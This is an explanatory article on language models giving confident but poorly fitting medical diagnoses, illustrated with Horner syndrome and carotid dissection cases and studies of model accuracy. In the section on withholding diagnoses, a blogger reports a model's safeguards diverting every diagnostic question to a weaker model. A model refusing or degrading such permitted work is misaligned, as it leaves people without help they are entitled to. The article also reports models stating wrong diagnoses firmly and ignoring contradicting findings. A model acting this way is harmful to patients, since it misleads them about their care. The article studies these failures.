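# Confident but wrong diagnoses from language models: labels that fit the symptoms poorly, and how to detect them

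## What a poorly fitting diagnosis is

Many people now describe their symptoms to chatbots such as ChatGPT and ask what is wrong with them, and doctors have tried the same with case notes. These chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it. The answer is often right. Sometimes, though, the model gives a poorly fitting diagnosis. It names a specific, well-known condition that explains some of the patient's findings but conflicts with others or leaves them unexplained, and it words the answer as firmly as a correct one. A finding is any symptom, sign or test result, or a relevant absence such as "no fever". A finding conflicts with a diagnosis if the diagnosis makes it unlikely.

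Horner syndrome is a useful example because it is easy to name but hard to explain. It consists of a drooping upper eyelid and a small pupil on the same side, sometimes with a loss of sweating on that side of the face. These signs come from damage to the nerves that serve the eye, which many different diseases can cause. *Horner syndrome due to ipsilateral internal carotid artery dissection* (Wole, Diel and colleagues, 2020) describes a 61-year-old man who came to an emergency department after three or four days of constant, dull pain behind his right eye, spreading to the jaw. A few days before the pain began, he had slipped out of a chair and landed hard. His wife thought his right eye looked smaller. In dim light his right pupil measured 4 millimetres and his left 6, and his right eyelid drooped. A scan showed bleeding inside the wall of the right internal carotid artery, a main vessel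 supplying the brain. In this condition, called carotid dissection, the artery's inner lining tears, and blood enters the wall and narrows the artery. A clot can form there and cause a stroke.

Suppose a chatbot receives this history and answers "Horner syndrome due to cluster headache". Cluster headache causes short, severe attacks of pain around one eye, and some patients also get a drooping lid and a small pupil with them. The answer therefore explains the eye signs but not pain that has lasted for days without a break, and it gives no reason to scan the neck. The chatbot is right about Horner syndrome but wrong about its cause, which determines the treatment.

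### One pathway, many causes

The eyelid and pupil look much the same wherever the damage lies, because they sit at the end of a long chain of nerves. StatPearls' *Horner Syndrome* (2023), an entry in an online medical reference, describes the chain as three neurons, nerve cells that carry a signal from the brain to the eye. The first starts in the hypothalamus, deep in the brain, and runs through the brainstem and down the spinal cord to near where the neck meets the chest. The second leaves the cord, crosses the top of the lung and runs up the neck to connect with the third near the angle of the jaw. The third follows the wall of the internal carotid artery into the skull, passes through the cavernous sinus, a space behind the eye, and ends in two small muscles. One widens the pupil, and the other, Müller's muscle, raises the upper eyelid by about 2 millimetres. Without the signal, the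 pupil stays small, which is most visible in the dark, and the lid droops slightly.

Other nerves run alongside each stretch of the pathway, and whatever damages the pathway often damages them too. Doctors therefore use the findings that accompany the eye signs to look for the cause.

In the brainstem, the first neuron lies close to nerve tracts for balance and pain. A stroke there, called Wallenberg syndrome, numbs the face on the side of the stroke and the body on the opposite side, and can cause vertigo, hoarseness and trouble swallowing. *Horner syndrome*, a review by Kanagalingam and Miller (2015), cites a series of 33 patients with strokes in this area. Of these patients, 91% had Horner syndrome, 85% had clumsy movement on the side of the stroke, and 85% had dulled pain sensation on the opposite side. Vertigo was less common, so its absence is weaker evidence against such a stroke than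 the absence of crossed numbness.

A tumour at the top of the lung can press on both the second neuron and the nerves to the arm. The patient then has shoulder pain, tingling down the inner arm into the ring and little fingers, and a weak or wasted hand. Doctors call this Pancoast syndrome.

Carotid dissection affects the third neuron, higher up, and typically also causes pain in the neck, face or jaw. It usually leaves sweating intact because the fibres for most of the face's sweat glands branch off along a different artery. Cluster headache also affects the third neuron, but its pain comes in short attacks that recur over weeks, with a watering eye and a blocked or runny nose.

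*Horner's Syndrome (due to Cluster Headache)* (Graff and Lee, 2005) reports a patient with this history. The case, like that of the man with the torn artery, is in the University of Iowa's online collection of teaching cases. The patient was a 46-year-old smoker who had had throbbing headaches on the right side for three to four weeks, each lasting less than two hours and often accompanied by a runny nose. His first doctor treated him for sinusitis, which explained the headache and the runny nose, but the treatment did nothing. Two weeks later the patient added that the attacks came at varied times and that keeping still made them worse, and the doctor changed the diagnosis to cluster headache. Doctors, too, make poorly fitting diagnoses, and this one was made partly because the patient had said so little at the first visit.

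Eye drops that test the nerve endings then showed that the fault was in this patient's third neuron. This did not settle the cause, because a dissection damages the same neuron. His doctors scanned the whole pathway, from the hypothalamus to the upper chest, and attributed the eye symptoms to cluster headache only after finding nothing.

### How two findings overturn a diagnosis

The two Iowa patients differ most clearly in the time course of their pain. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much such a difference can matter.

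In a hypothetical case, a patient has a painful Horner syndrome that only cluster headache or dissection could have caused. Cluster headache starts out four times as likely as dissection, so its probability is 80%. Each finding then multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the finding's probability under one diagnosis divided by its probability under the other. The drooping eyelid and small pupil are equally probable under both diagnoses, but neck pain is 4 times as probable under dissection, and steady pain for three days is 10 times as probable.

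| Finding added | Times likelier under dissection | Odds, cluster headache to dissection | Chance of cluster headache |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Drooping lid, small pupil | 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Neck pain | 4 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Steady pain for three days | 10 | 1 to 10 | about 9% |

The final odds are 4 ÷ (1 × 4 × 10) = 0.1, or 1 to 10, which is a probability of 1 in 11, about 9%. A model that considers the eyelid and pupil but leaves out the last two findings stays at 80%. Its answer would not look careless, since the starting odds are reasonable and the eye signs do fit.

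Multiplying the ratios assumes that the findings are independent once the diagnosis is fixed, but in real patients they may occur together. If steady pain were only 3 times likelier under dissection in people who already have neck pain, the odds of cluster headache to dissection would be 4 to 12. Dissection would still be more likely, but cluster headache would have a 25% chance. The assumption that the eye signs favour neither diagnosis, if anything, overstates the chance of cluster headache. According to Wole and colleagues, about half of carotid dissections compress the nerve fibres that run to the eye, while Kanagalingam and Miller give a range of 5% to 22% for temporary Horner syndrome in cluster headache. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different groups of patients, but it suggests a ratio between 2 and 10 in favour of dissection.

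Stating the label firmly does further harm. Even at the starting odds, one such patient in five has a torn artery, which is reason enough for a scan. The American Academy of Ophthalmology (2016) advises doctors to treat a painful Horner syndrome as a carotid dissection until shown otherwise, and it gives this advice in a report on a patient who did have cluster headaches. The answer "probably cluster headache, but rule out dissection" leads to the scan, while "cluster headache" alone may not.

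*Carotid dissection mimicking a new attack of cluster headache* (Candeloro, Canavero and colleagues, 2013) describes a patient for whom the starting odds must have favored cluster headache by far more than 4 to 1. He was 39 and had had cluster headaches since he was 19, with attacks of about half an hour that included a small pupil and a drooping lid. He came to an emergency department with his usual signs in the usual eye, but this time the pain had lasted 12 hours. The doctors looked further because of this difference. The first scan of the arteries seemed clear, and so did an ultrasound the next day. An MRI a few hours later showed blood in the wall of the right carotid artery. Candeloro and colleagues write that only the time course of the pain set the dissection apart from his usual attacks.

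### The forms the error takes

The imagined answer about the 61-year-old man gives the right syndrome and the wrong cause. This kind of error is easy to miss because a patient who looks up Horner syndrome will recognise his own eyelid and pupil in the description, and a grader who searches the answer for "Horner syndrome" will mark it correct. The answer conflicts with details that bear only on the cause, such as how long the pain has lasted and what happened in the days before it.

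A model can also name a rare or overly specific syndrome that the case doesn't support. A narrow label can never be more probable than the broad one that contains it, since everyone with the narrow condition also has the broad one. Each extra detail in the name needs its own supporting finding. Raeder paratrigeminal syndrome, for instance, combines headache and Horner syndrome with impairment of the trigeminal nerve, which carries feeling from the face. One line in StatPearls links the syndrome to any face or eye pain with a small pupil and a drooping lid, and only a later passage adds the trigeminal impairment. Someone who relied on the first line alone could give this diagnosis to the man with the torn artery, who had reported no change in sensation.

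A diagnosis also fits poorly when it is stated firmly but the facts don't settle it, even if none of them conflict with it. Suppose a patient has a drooping eyelid, a small pupil and no other complaint. These are signs of Horner syndrome, and Kanagalingam and Miller cite a series of 450 people with the syndrome in which doctors could identify a cause for 270. A chatbot that names a single cause from the eye signs alone is guessing, even if it turns out to be right. A full history may not be enough either. Candeloro and colleagues mention an earlier report of a dissection whose pain and eye signs both resembled those of cluster headache, so only further tests could tell the two apart.

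*ChatGPT in Ophthalmology* (Toledano, Raz Gatt and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a correct diagnosis can depend on examination findings. The researchers wrote up 63 patients from the eye department of an Israeli hospital and asked GPT-5, a model OpenAI released in August 2025, for the three most likely diagnoses. Its first choice was right in 54% of cases when it had only the medical history, and in 84% when it also had the findings of the eye examination. Senior doctors improved from 55% to 77% on the same material, so the history alone was weak evidence for them too. A model that stated each of those history-only first choices as fact would have been wrong nearly half the time.

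These forms need different remedies. Checking whether the diagnosis explains each finding can catch the three-day pain or the missing facial numbness, but it will reveal no contradiction in a guess that agrees with the only two findings on record.

A plausible explanation is little evidence that a diagnosis is correct. *Evaluating the competence of large language models in ophthalmology clinical practice* includes an exam question about a 25-year-old woman whose right eye had opened less than her left since birth. The lid was the same in the morning and evening, and chewing did not affect it. The first detail counts against myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease in which the lid tires during the day, and the second counts against a nerve miswiring, present from birth, that makes the lid move with the jaw. Five models made the same mistake on this question, and each gave a plausible account of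 its reasoning.

### The 2023 test of 22 eye cases

An early test included both Iowa patients. In *ChatGPT Assisting Diagnosis of Neuro-ophthalmology Diseases Based on Case Reports*, Madadi, Delsoz and colleagues (2023) gave 22 written cases from the Iowa collection to ChatGPT 3.5 and the newer ChatGPT 4 and asked for the most probable diagnosis in each. Two neuro-ophthalmologists, who specialize in the nerves of the eye, worked through the same cases without seeing the answers. ChatGPT 3.5 got 13 right, ChatGPT 4 got 18, and the specialists got 19 each.

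Both versions named the right underlying cause for both Horner patients. But ChatGPT 3.5 labeled the cluster headache more specifically as "Cluster-Tic Syndrome", a variant in which brief electric-shock pains in the face accompany the cluster attacks. Graff and Lee's patient had throbbing pain that lasted up to two hours, and their report mentions no shocks. The graders seem to have counted this answer as an error, because the published total is 13 correct answers and 13 of the model's other answers match the reference diagnosis more or less exactly.

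Elsewhere ChatGPT 3.5 put a better-known label in place of the right one.

| Diagnosis in the Iowa collection | ChatGPT 3.5 | ChatGPT 4 | The two specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leber hereditary optic neuropathy (inherited loss of vision) | Idiopathic intracranial hypertension | Papilledema (swelling of the optic disc) | Both right |
| Optic nerve drusen (deposits in the optic nerve) | Papilledema from idiopathic intracranial hypertension | Right | Both right |
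| Idiopathic orbital myositis (inflamed eye muscles) | Thyroid eye disease | Right | One right, one chose thyroid eye disease |
| Recurrent neuroretinitis (inflamed optic nerve and retina) | Multiple sclerosis | Optic neuritis | Both chose optic neuritis |

Idiopathic intracranial hypertension is raised pressure around the brain with no known cause, and it makes the optic discs swell. ChatGPT 3.5 gave this diagnosis in three of the 22 cases and was right in one. The wrong diagnoses in the table are reasonable, since they resemble the correct ones. Drusen can make a healthy disc look swollen, and thyroid disease also inflames the eye muscles. One specialist made the thyroid mistake too, and nobody diagnosed the neuroretinitis case correctly. The results give only labels, without reasoning, so they show which diagnosis replaced which but not whether the model overlooked a conflicting finding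 or was never given a decisive one.

The models may also have produced the right answers from memory, since both Horner cases were online before September 2021, when the models' training data ended. Madadi and colleagues argue that a model with access to the collection would have made fewer errors. This is weak evidence, because a model can train on a page and still fail to reproduce it. They also note that several cases were classic presentations full of "buzzword" descriptions, which ordinary patients seldom supply.

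These scores are now out of date. Hussain, Delsoz and colleagues report in *Performance of DeepSeek, Qwen 2.5 MAX, and ChatGPT Assisting in Diagnosis* that by March 2025 OpenAI's o1 had correctly diagnosed 21 of 22 neuro-ophthalmology cases from the same Iowa collection.

### Keeping the list open

People at home mention symptoms as they notice them rather than writing a vignette. Orenstein describes doing this in the essay *ChatGPT sent me to the ER*. He woke with pain through the left side of his head, in the neck, the jaw and behind the eye. He grinds his teeth at night, and ChatGPT agreed with him that a strained jaw joint was the likely cause. The next day his neck hurt more than his jaw. That evening he saw in the mirror that his left eyelid was drooping and told ChatGPT. It then suggested a sinus infection, conjunctivitis or cluster headache, with Horner syndrome as a less likely possibility,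 and recommended that he see someone soon, ideally the same day.

He had eighteen dinner guests due in an hour and planned to carry on with the dinner. ChatGPT then offered to list the signs that would call for an emergency department, and he accepted. The reply named carotid dissection as an uncommon but serious possibility and listed six warning signs. The third was a smaller left pupil, especially in dim light. He checked, and his left pupil was smaller. ChatGPT told him to go to the emergency department at once, and a CT scan confirmed that his left carotid artery had dissected. He spent two nights in hospital, and two days after he went home his eyelid and pupils were back to normal.

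Orenstein later found that the first reply in the chat had mentioned carotid dissection as a remote possibility. The benign diagnoses ranked above it for two days, but it stayed on the list. That ranking was defensible on the first morning, because jaw strain is common and dissection is rare. It was harder to defend once he had a drooping eyelid as well as neck pain, because conjunctivitis explains the eyelid but not the neck pain. The second list also wrongly treated Horner syndrome and cluster headache as competing diagnoses, when cluster headache can cause Horner syndrome. Nobody had looked for the decisive finding, which emerged only because he said yes to an optional question. Because this is one survivor's account, it can't show how often such chats end well.

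Here ChatGPT kept a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the findings, which stays open while more is learned. For a painful Horner syndrome, the list might include carotid dissection, cluster headache, and a mass in the neck or behind the eye.

Doctors use the term "premature closure" for settling on a diagnosis before there is enough information to support it, as when a doctor hears "headache and runny nose", decides on sinusitis and doesn't ask how long the attacks last. In *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005), Graber and colleagues examined 100 diagnostic errors by hospital physicians and other internists, 90 of which involved injury to the patient and 33 a death. According to *Diagnostic errors by medical students*, which summarises that work, the doctor's thinking contributed to three quarters of the errors, and premature closure was the most common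 mistake of that kind.

Researchers long inferred premature closure from wrong final diagnoses. Al Essa and colleagues tried to observe it directly in a randomised experiment, *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*. They gave medical students cases in which a distracting feature appeared early, late or not at all (Norman 2026, *The stories the data can tell*). Such a feature suggests a wrong diagnosis but is also connected with the right one, much like the runny nose in the cluster headache case. Students who saw it early spent less time on the case, as we would expect from premature closure. If the two diagnoses had simply competed for their attention, they should have spent more. The cases were hard even without the distracting feature, and students then got only 27% right.

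Premature closure is usually seen as a cognitive bias in its own right, as Norman describes. Al Essa and colleagues reject that view and treat it as a result of a doctor's confidence in an early, misleading hypothesis, with lack of knowledge as one reason people are susceptible. On either view, the term describes how someone reached an answer, whereas "poorly fitting" describes the answer itself. A doctor may settle on a diagnosis early and be right, and a model may go through every finding at length and still name a condition that does not fit.

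### Measuring confidence

Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are right. If a model attaches "90% sure" to 100 diagnoses and 90 of them are correct, it is well calibrated at that level; if only 60 are correct, it is overconfident. A single case can't establish calibration, because a model that gave cluster headache an 80% chance and turned out to be wrong might still be perfectly calibrated over many patients.

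AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score picks out errors. It is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if a model gives five diagnoses, lower confidence can count as more suspect. The two wrong diagnoses have confidences of 70% and 95%, and the three right ones have 90%, 90% and 99%, which makes six pairs of one wrong and one right diagnosis. The wrong diagnosis at 70% has lower confidence than all three right ones, and the wrong one at 95% has lower confidence only than the right one at 99%. The wrong diagnosis is therefore ranked as more suspect in four of the six pairs, which gives an AUROC of about 0.67.

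A model can do well on calibration and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. If it gives every diagnosis 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time, its calibration is perfect, but its AUROC is 0.5 because the confidence is the same for every patient and can't help anyone decide who needs a second look. If it gives every right diagnosis 99% confidence and every wrong one 97%, its AUROC is 1, but a patient who sees 97% next to a wrong diagnosis has no reason to doubt it.

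## The view that these errors are fading as models improve

One view is that poorly fitting diagnoses are mostly a fault of older models. On this view, a good current model gives a wrong label less often than a doctor with the same information, and withholding its diagnosis also does harm. The main evidence is *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026), which compared OpenAI's o1 models with hundreds of doctors. Five of its six experiments used written cases, and the sixth used the records of real emergency patients.

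### Five experiments on written cases

The first experiment used 143 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes difficult real cases for teaching. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, read each case and listed possible diagnoses. The right diagnosis was on the list in 78% of cases and came first in 52%. The model also chose the right next test in 87.5% of the 136 cases where the question applied. Some of the cases may have been in its training data, but it did almost as well on cases published after that data ended (73.5%) as on earlier ones (79.8%), and the gap could easily be due to chance.

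Three more experiments reused cases that earlier studies had given to doctors and GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. The table also includes the 70 journal cases that GPT-4 had already attempted.

| Test | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 journal cases: exact or very close diagnosis on the list | 89% | 73% | – |
| 20 teaching cases in four stages: perfect scores for written reasoning | 78 of 80 | 47 of 80 | Senior doctors 28 of 80, trainees 16 of 72 |
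| 5 cases on what to do next: median score | 89% | 42% | 34%, or 41% with GPT-4's help |
| 6 unpublished diagnostic cases: median score | 97% | 92% | 74%, or 76% with GPT-4's help |

The gaps in the last row were not statistically significant. For the teaching cases, doctors had listed "cannot-miss" diagnoses, dangerous conditions that anyone assessing the patient should consider. The model named a median of 92% of them from the first description of the patient, which was not significantly more than GPT-4 or the doctors named. This result bears most directly on a painful Horner syndrome.

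In the fifth experiment, the model estimated the probability of a disease before and after a test, and the researchers compared its estimates with those of 553 clinicians. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, gives the figures. After a positive stress test for heart disease, the model's median estimate was 11%, at the top of the 2–11% range that experts derived from published research, while the clinicians' was 70%. But after a positive test for a urinary tract infection, the model's estimate was 90% and the clinicians' was 80%, when the reference value was at most 8.3%. The model was usually closer to the reference values than the clinicians were, but it could still give a very high probability to a disease that the patient probably didn't have.

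### Seventy-six emergency patients

The sixth experiment used the full version of o1. Brodeur and colleagues took the records of 76 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston at three moments: when a nurse first assessed them (triage), when an emergency doctor saw them, and when the hospital admitted them. The model and two senior internal medicine doctors each read the same text and listed up to five diagnoses. Two other doctors graded the lists without knowing who had written them. The graders usually couldn't identify the source, with one answering "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%.

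| Moment | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67% | 55% | 50% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72% | 62% | 53% |
| Admission | 82% | 79% | 70% |

The percentages are the share of lists that contained the right diagnosis or something very close to it. At triage, the model's lists did so for 51 patients, compared with 42 and 38 for the doctors. The model's advantage was largest at triage, when the record held the least information, and the differences were significant only at the first two moments.

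Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes one of the patients, who had a blood clot in the lungs and improved at first but then got worse. The medical team suspected that the medication wasn't working. The model instead pointed to the patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart, and it was right. The model used a finding that the doctors' explanation had left out, which is the reverse of the error in the cluster headache example.

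The comparison is fair in that both sides read the same text, but neither doctor could examine the patient or ask a question. According to the 2024 version, the triage record also included a presumptive diagnosis, and the later records included the treating doctors' assessments. The 82% at admission therefore partly measures how well the model read what doctors had already concluded. At triage, none of the model's five suggestions was very close to the right diagnosis for 25 of the 76 patients.

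### What counts as "very close"

The graders used the Bond scale, which rates a list of diagnoses by its best entry. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023) gives the scale's wording. A list scores 5 if it includes the correct diagnosis, 4 if it includes something "very close, but not an exact match", 3 if it includes something closely related that might have helped to find the diagnosis, and less if its best entry is more remote. The emergency figures count both 4s and 5s as successes.

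Suppose the only entry for the 61-year-old man with the torn artery is "Horner syndrome due to cluster headache". A grader who takes the correct answer to be "Horner syndrome due to carotid dissection" could defend a 4, because the syndrome matches. If the correct answer is just "carotid dissection", a 3 seems fairer, because the entry names a different disease but might lead a doctor to examine the nerve pathway. The wording allows either score, but only the 4 counts as a success. The right syndrome with the wrong cause can therefore count as nearly correct, even though the patient may go home without a scan.

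The score also doesn't depend on the order of the list. If cluster headache comes first and carotid dissection fifth, the list still scores 5. In one of the journal cases, the patient had an infection with the bacterium *Erysipelothrix rhusiopathiae*, but the model's list had skin anthrax as the most likely diagnosis and the true infection third. The graders gave the list a 5, and the 2024 version presents it as an example of a correct diagnosis, although a patient who had asked for a single answer would have been told anthrax.

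Reported accuracy depends heavily on what counts as correct. On the 143 journal cases, o1-preview was 52% accurate if only its first diagnosis counts, 78% if the right diagnosis can appear anywhere on its list, and 98% if a helpful suggestion is enough. In about a quarter of the cases, the right diagnosis was on the list but below a wrong one.

Several of the same researchers later showed how much guessing can raise the score of a long list of diagnoses. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) trained a model to grade answers as the doctors had. They then gave GPT-5 only the opening, about 40 words, of each of 50 journal cases published since the start of 2025, after GPT-5's training data ended. Its list of ten diagnoses earned credit in 42% of cases, but its first diagnosis was right in only 12%. They suggest that such scoring "may reward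 good guesses". They also describe o1 as performing "on par" with the emergency study's doctors, a more modest claim than the original one that it outperformed them.

### A diagnostic chatbot in a clinic

The emergency patients never spoke to the model, but *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, March 2026) tested AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), which talks to patients directly and is built on Google's Gemini 2.5 models. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with urgent but non-emergency complaints chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an appointment at a Boston primary care clinic. AMIE asked about their symptoms and then offered possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. A physician watched every chat live and could stop it.

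The analysis covers the 98 patients who also attended their appointment. Eight weeks later, three doctors used the patients' records to settle the final diagnoses. AMIE's list included the final diagnosis or something very close for 88 patients (90%). It was among the first three for 73 (75%) and came first for 55 (56%). Of the 88 lists, 80 contained the exact diagnosis. No test had confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 patients, which makes the final diagnoses less certain.

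Reviewers also compared AMIE's lists with those of the patients' own doctors, without knowing which was which. They rated the two equal for 67 patients, preferred the doctor's for 18 and preferred AMIE's for 13. Unlike AMIE, the doctors could examine the patient and consult the medical record, and many had also read the AMIE chat. Their plans for tests and treatment were also more practical and cheaper.

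No supervisor had to stop a chat, whether because of risk of harm, distress or a patient's request. Supervisors stepped in with a remark three times: to rule out a possible emergency, to explain when to seek emergency care, and to correct AMIE about the date of an operation. This is encouraging, but the clinic had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints. A man with a newly drooping eyelid and neck pain should have gone to an emergency department instead. AMIE also presented its diagnoses tentatively, as a list, so its safety record doesn't show that a chatbot that states one diagnosis firmly would be safe.

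### The argument against withholding a diagnosis

If models are this accurate, refusing to give a diagnosis has a downside. Tangent, a blogger who works in a hospital, makes this argument most bluntly in *A Plea to the Labs*. Tangent asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to interpret a difficult heart tracing, but the model's safeguards passed the question to an older model, Opus 4.8. The same happened with every other case that called for a diagnosis, so Tangent still got diagnoses, but from a weaker model.

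Tangent argues that a refusal should be judged against what the person will otherwise rely on. Doctors also make mistakes, and the essay cites estimates that preventable medical errors kill 44,000 to 98,000 people a year in the United States. Medicine has largely stopped deciding for patients what they may know, and accepts that some will use good advice badly. The essay concludes that a chatbot should give its best diagnosis with a short warning that it may be wrong. Brodeur and colleagues argue more mildly that wider use of these tools might reduce the costs of diagnostic error, delay and lack of access. In Reason's *AI is already beating human doctors in medical tests* (2026), Elizabeth Nolan Brown argues that AI could do more to assist doctors "if we let them".

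Orenstein's torn artery supports part of this argument, since a chatbot that refused to discuss possible causes might have left him at his dinner party. But the chatbot helped him by giving a list that included the dangerous possibility, together with a sign he could check. A firm diagnosis of cluster headache could have been worse than a refusal with advice to see a doctor that evening. The argument is strong against refusing to discuss diagnoses at all, but it doesn't show that a model should commit to one.

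The essay also sounds more certain than its evidence justifies. The death toll covers medical errors of every kind, so it is weak evidence of how often doctors misdiagnose. Tangent relies heavily on personal experience with hard cases and admits that getting the best answer still takes some skill, such as choosing the right software and the highest effort setting. Most people who describe a drooping eyelid to a chatbot won't do either of these things.

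### Does the error rate fall with each generation?

If this view is right, a new model should make fewer errors than its predecessor on the same cases under the same scoring. The eye cases from Iowa fit this prediction, since scores rose from ChatGPT 3.5 to ChatGPT 4 and again with o1. The 70 journal cases also fit, with o1-preview scoring higher than GPT-4 on 17 and lower on 5, though those five show that a better model can still fail where its predecessor succeeded. In October 2026, Microsoft reported that its tool was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*).

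Newer models also seem to make better use of findings as they arrive. Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, revealed 377 journal cases step by step to GPT-4o and the newer o3. After the first step, GPT-4o listed the right diagnosis in 24% of cases and o3 in 27%. By the fifth, GPT-4o had gained 15 percentage points and o3 had gained 28. These gains are more relevant here than the final scores, because a model that settles on an early label and ignores later findings should improve little.

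Progress is less clear on other measures. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that o1-preview did not clearly improve on GPT-4 in naming cannot-miss diagnoses or in the six unpublished cases. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) reports that the 21 models in a test called PrIME-LLM were worse at listing possible diagnoses than at naming the final one. None of these studies counted how often a wrong diagnosis conflicted with a clinical finding, so they can't show whether poorly fitting diagnoses are declining as fast as wrong answers in general.

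The *Science* study's results also have limits, which its researchers acknowledge. The model tested, o1, is old; Buckley calls it "kind of like ancient history" in Smithsonian magazine. If anything, its age supports the view that these errors are fading. The restriction to text is a more serious limit. Adam Rodman, a senior author, tells Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that models are good at combining information a physician has selected but poor at much of the work of gathering it. In the Horner case, someone has to dim the lights and compare the pupils before they can describe the finding to a model. Rodman also doubts that the model would have done as well with the records of a patient who had spent a month in hospital.

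Accuracy figures also leave out how confident the model was when it was wrong. The AMIE researchers examined this using the probabilities the system recorded internally during each chat. AMIE's confidence in its leading diagnosis rose as the conversation went on, whether or not that diagnosis was right. In the chats that ended with the right diagnosis ranked first, the extra questions also made the list of possible diagnoses more accurate. In the others, AMIE became more confident even though its list was about as accurate at the end as at the start.

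## The view that models do not weigh the findings that fail to fit

AMIE's growing confidence in wrong diagnoses may arise because models match a case to a familiar pattern and then give too little weight to the findings that contradict it. A model that mistakes the torn artery for cluster headache may well be able to state that cluster attacks are short, but on this view it fails to apply that fact to a man whose pain has lasted for days. More medical knowledge wouldn't correct this mistake, so better exam scores are weak evidence that it is disappearing.

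### A cough that began before the first pill

Peter Farag, an internal medicine doctor, wrote a test case that isolates this error. A woman with asthma and recent weight gain started coughing two months ago. At a routine check-up, she forgets to mention the cough, and her doctor finds high blood pressure and prescribes enalapril. The chatbot plays a lung specialist and must name the trigger of the cough. The prompt also tells it to ask for clarification until it is confident.

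Enalapril is an ACE inhibitor, a type of blood pressure drug well known for causing a dry cough. But in this case the cough began before the patient started the drug. If the drug had caused the cough, that order of events would have a probability of zero, so the diagnosis is wrong no matter how likely it was at the start.

*The Cough That Broke 12 LLMs* (Polevikov, 2026) reports that Farag gave the case to eight models in September 2025, and all eight attributed the cough to enalapril without first asking a question. Some didn't correct themselves even when he told them to write out a timeline. Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out that the cough had begun before the first dose, then ignored this. Some models also advised stopping the drug, which could leave the patient's high blood pressure untreated.

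In March 2026 Farag repeated the test with 13 models, most of them newer. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right every time, Grok 4.20 was right some of the time, and the other 11 were always wrong. In 40 runs by Farag, Grok almost always succeeded if it worked for more than 33 seconds and almost never if it stopped sooner. This version of Grok has several copies of the model debate the case, and it succeeded when one of them checked the order of events before the debate ended.

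A single case can show that the error happens, but not how often. Farag's answer key is also debatable. It names silent reflux, in which stomach acid reaches the throat without causing heartburn, as the trigger, but the only hint of this in the case is the weight gain. A model that blamed the woman's asthma would have failed Farag's test without contradicting the timeline. The models' choice of enalapril therefore supports the pattern-matching view, but their failure to identify reflux does not. Readers also have to infer the order of events from the detail that she forgot to mention the cough. Some models may have misread the order, but Gemini 2.5 Pro got it right and still answered incorrectly.

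### Questions written to defeat habit

Psychologists call it the Einstellung effect when a habit learned on earlier problems stops someone from seeing a better solution to a new one. To test language models for this effect, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote M-ARC, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions in which a familiar cue points to the wrong answer (*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*).

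In one question, a patient who takes a blood-thinning drug is less alert than usual. Doctors would normally order a head scan to look for bleeding in the brain, but this patient has no brain. Someone who realizes that this rules out a brain bleed will choose the option to gather more information. In another question, a blood pressure reading comes from an amputated limb. OpenAI's o1 followed the usual practice of rechecking a doubtful reading and suggested taking it on the forehead, with a special cuff that doesn't exist.

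The questions need little medical knowledge, and Kim and colleagues kept only those that at least two of three physicians thought fair for a new medical graduate. Five doctors averaged 66% on the test. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%, and o1 scored 48%.

Those results are now out of date. Much the same team repeated the test with newer models in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026). Claude Opus 4.1 scored 75%, and GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of Grok 4 also did about as well as the doctors. On the 20 questions that most of the doctors had missed, Claude Opus 4.1 was reliably right on 11 (at least 11 correct answers in 15 attempts) and reliably wrong on 5 (no more than 4 correct answers in 15).

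This is good evidence against the idea that language models in general can't override a habit. Whether the models now outperform doctors is less clear, because five people are a small sample and their average could plausibly lie anywhere from 55% to 75%. Kim and colleagues also put the questions online, so some newer models may have been trained on them.

### Changing the finding that decides

Few real patients have a finding that rules out the familiar diagnosis. More often a finding makes it less likely, as three days of steady pain does for cluster headache. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this situation in *MedEinst*, using 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. The two cases in a pair are nearly identical, but the second differs in the findings that decide between two diseases, so the correct diagnosis changes.

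A Horner pair might describe a man with a drooping eyelid, a small pupil and 40-minute attacks of pain, and then the same man with three days of neck pain instead. The first version suggests cluster headache, while the second suggests carotid dissection. A model that answers "cluster headache" both times has not given the changed findings enough weight. Chen and colleagues counted how often this happened among the pairs in which the model had diagnosed the first case correctly.

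| Model | First case right | Both cases right | Kept the old diagnosis after getting the first case right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 16% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 11% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42% | 11% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 12% | 43% |

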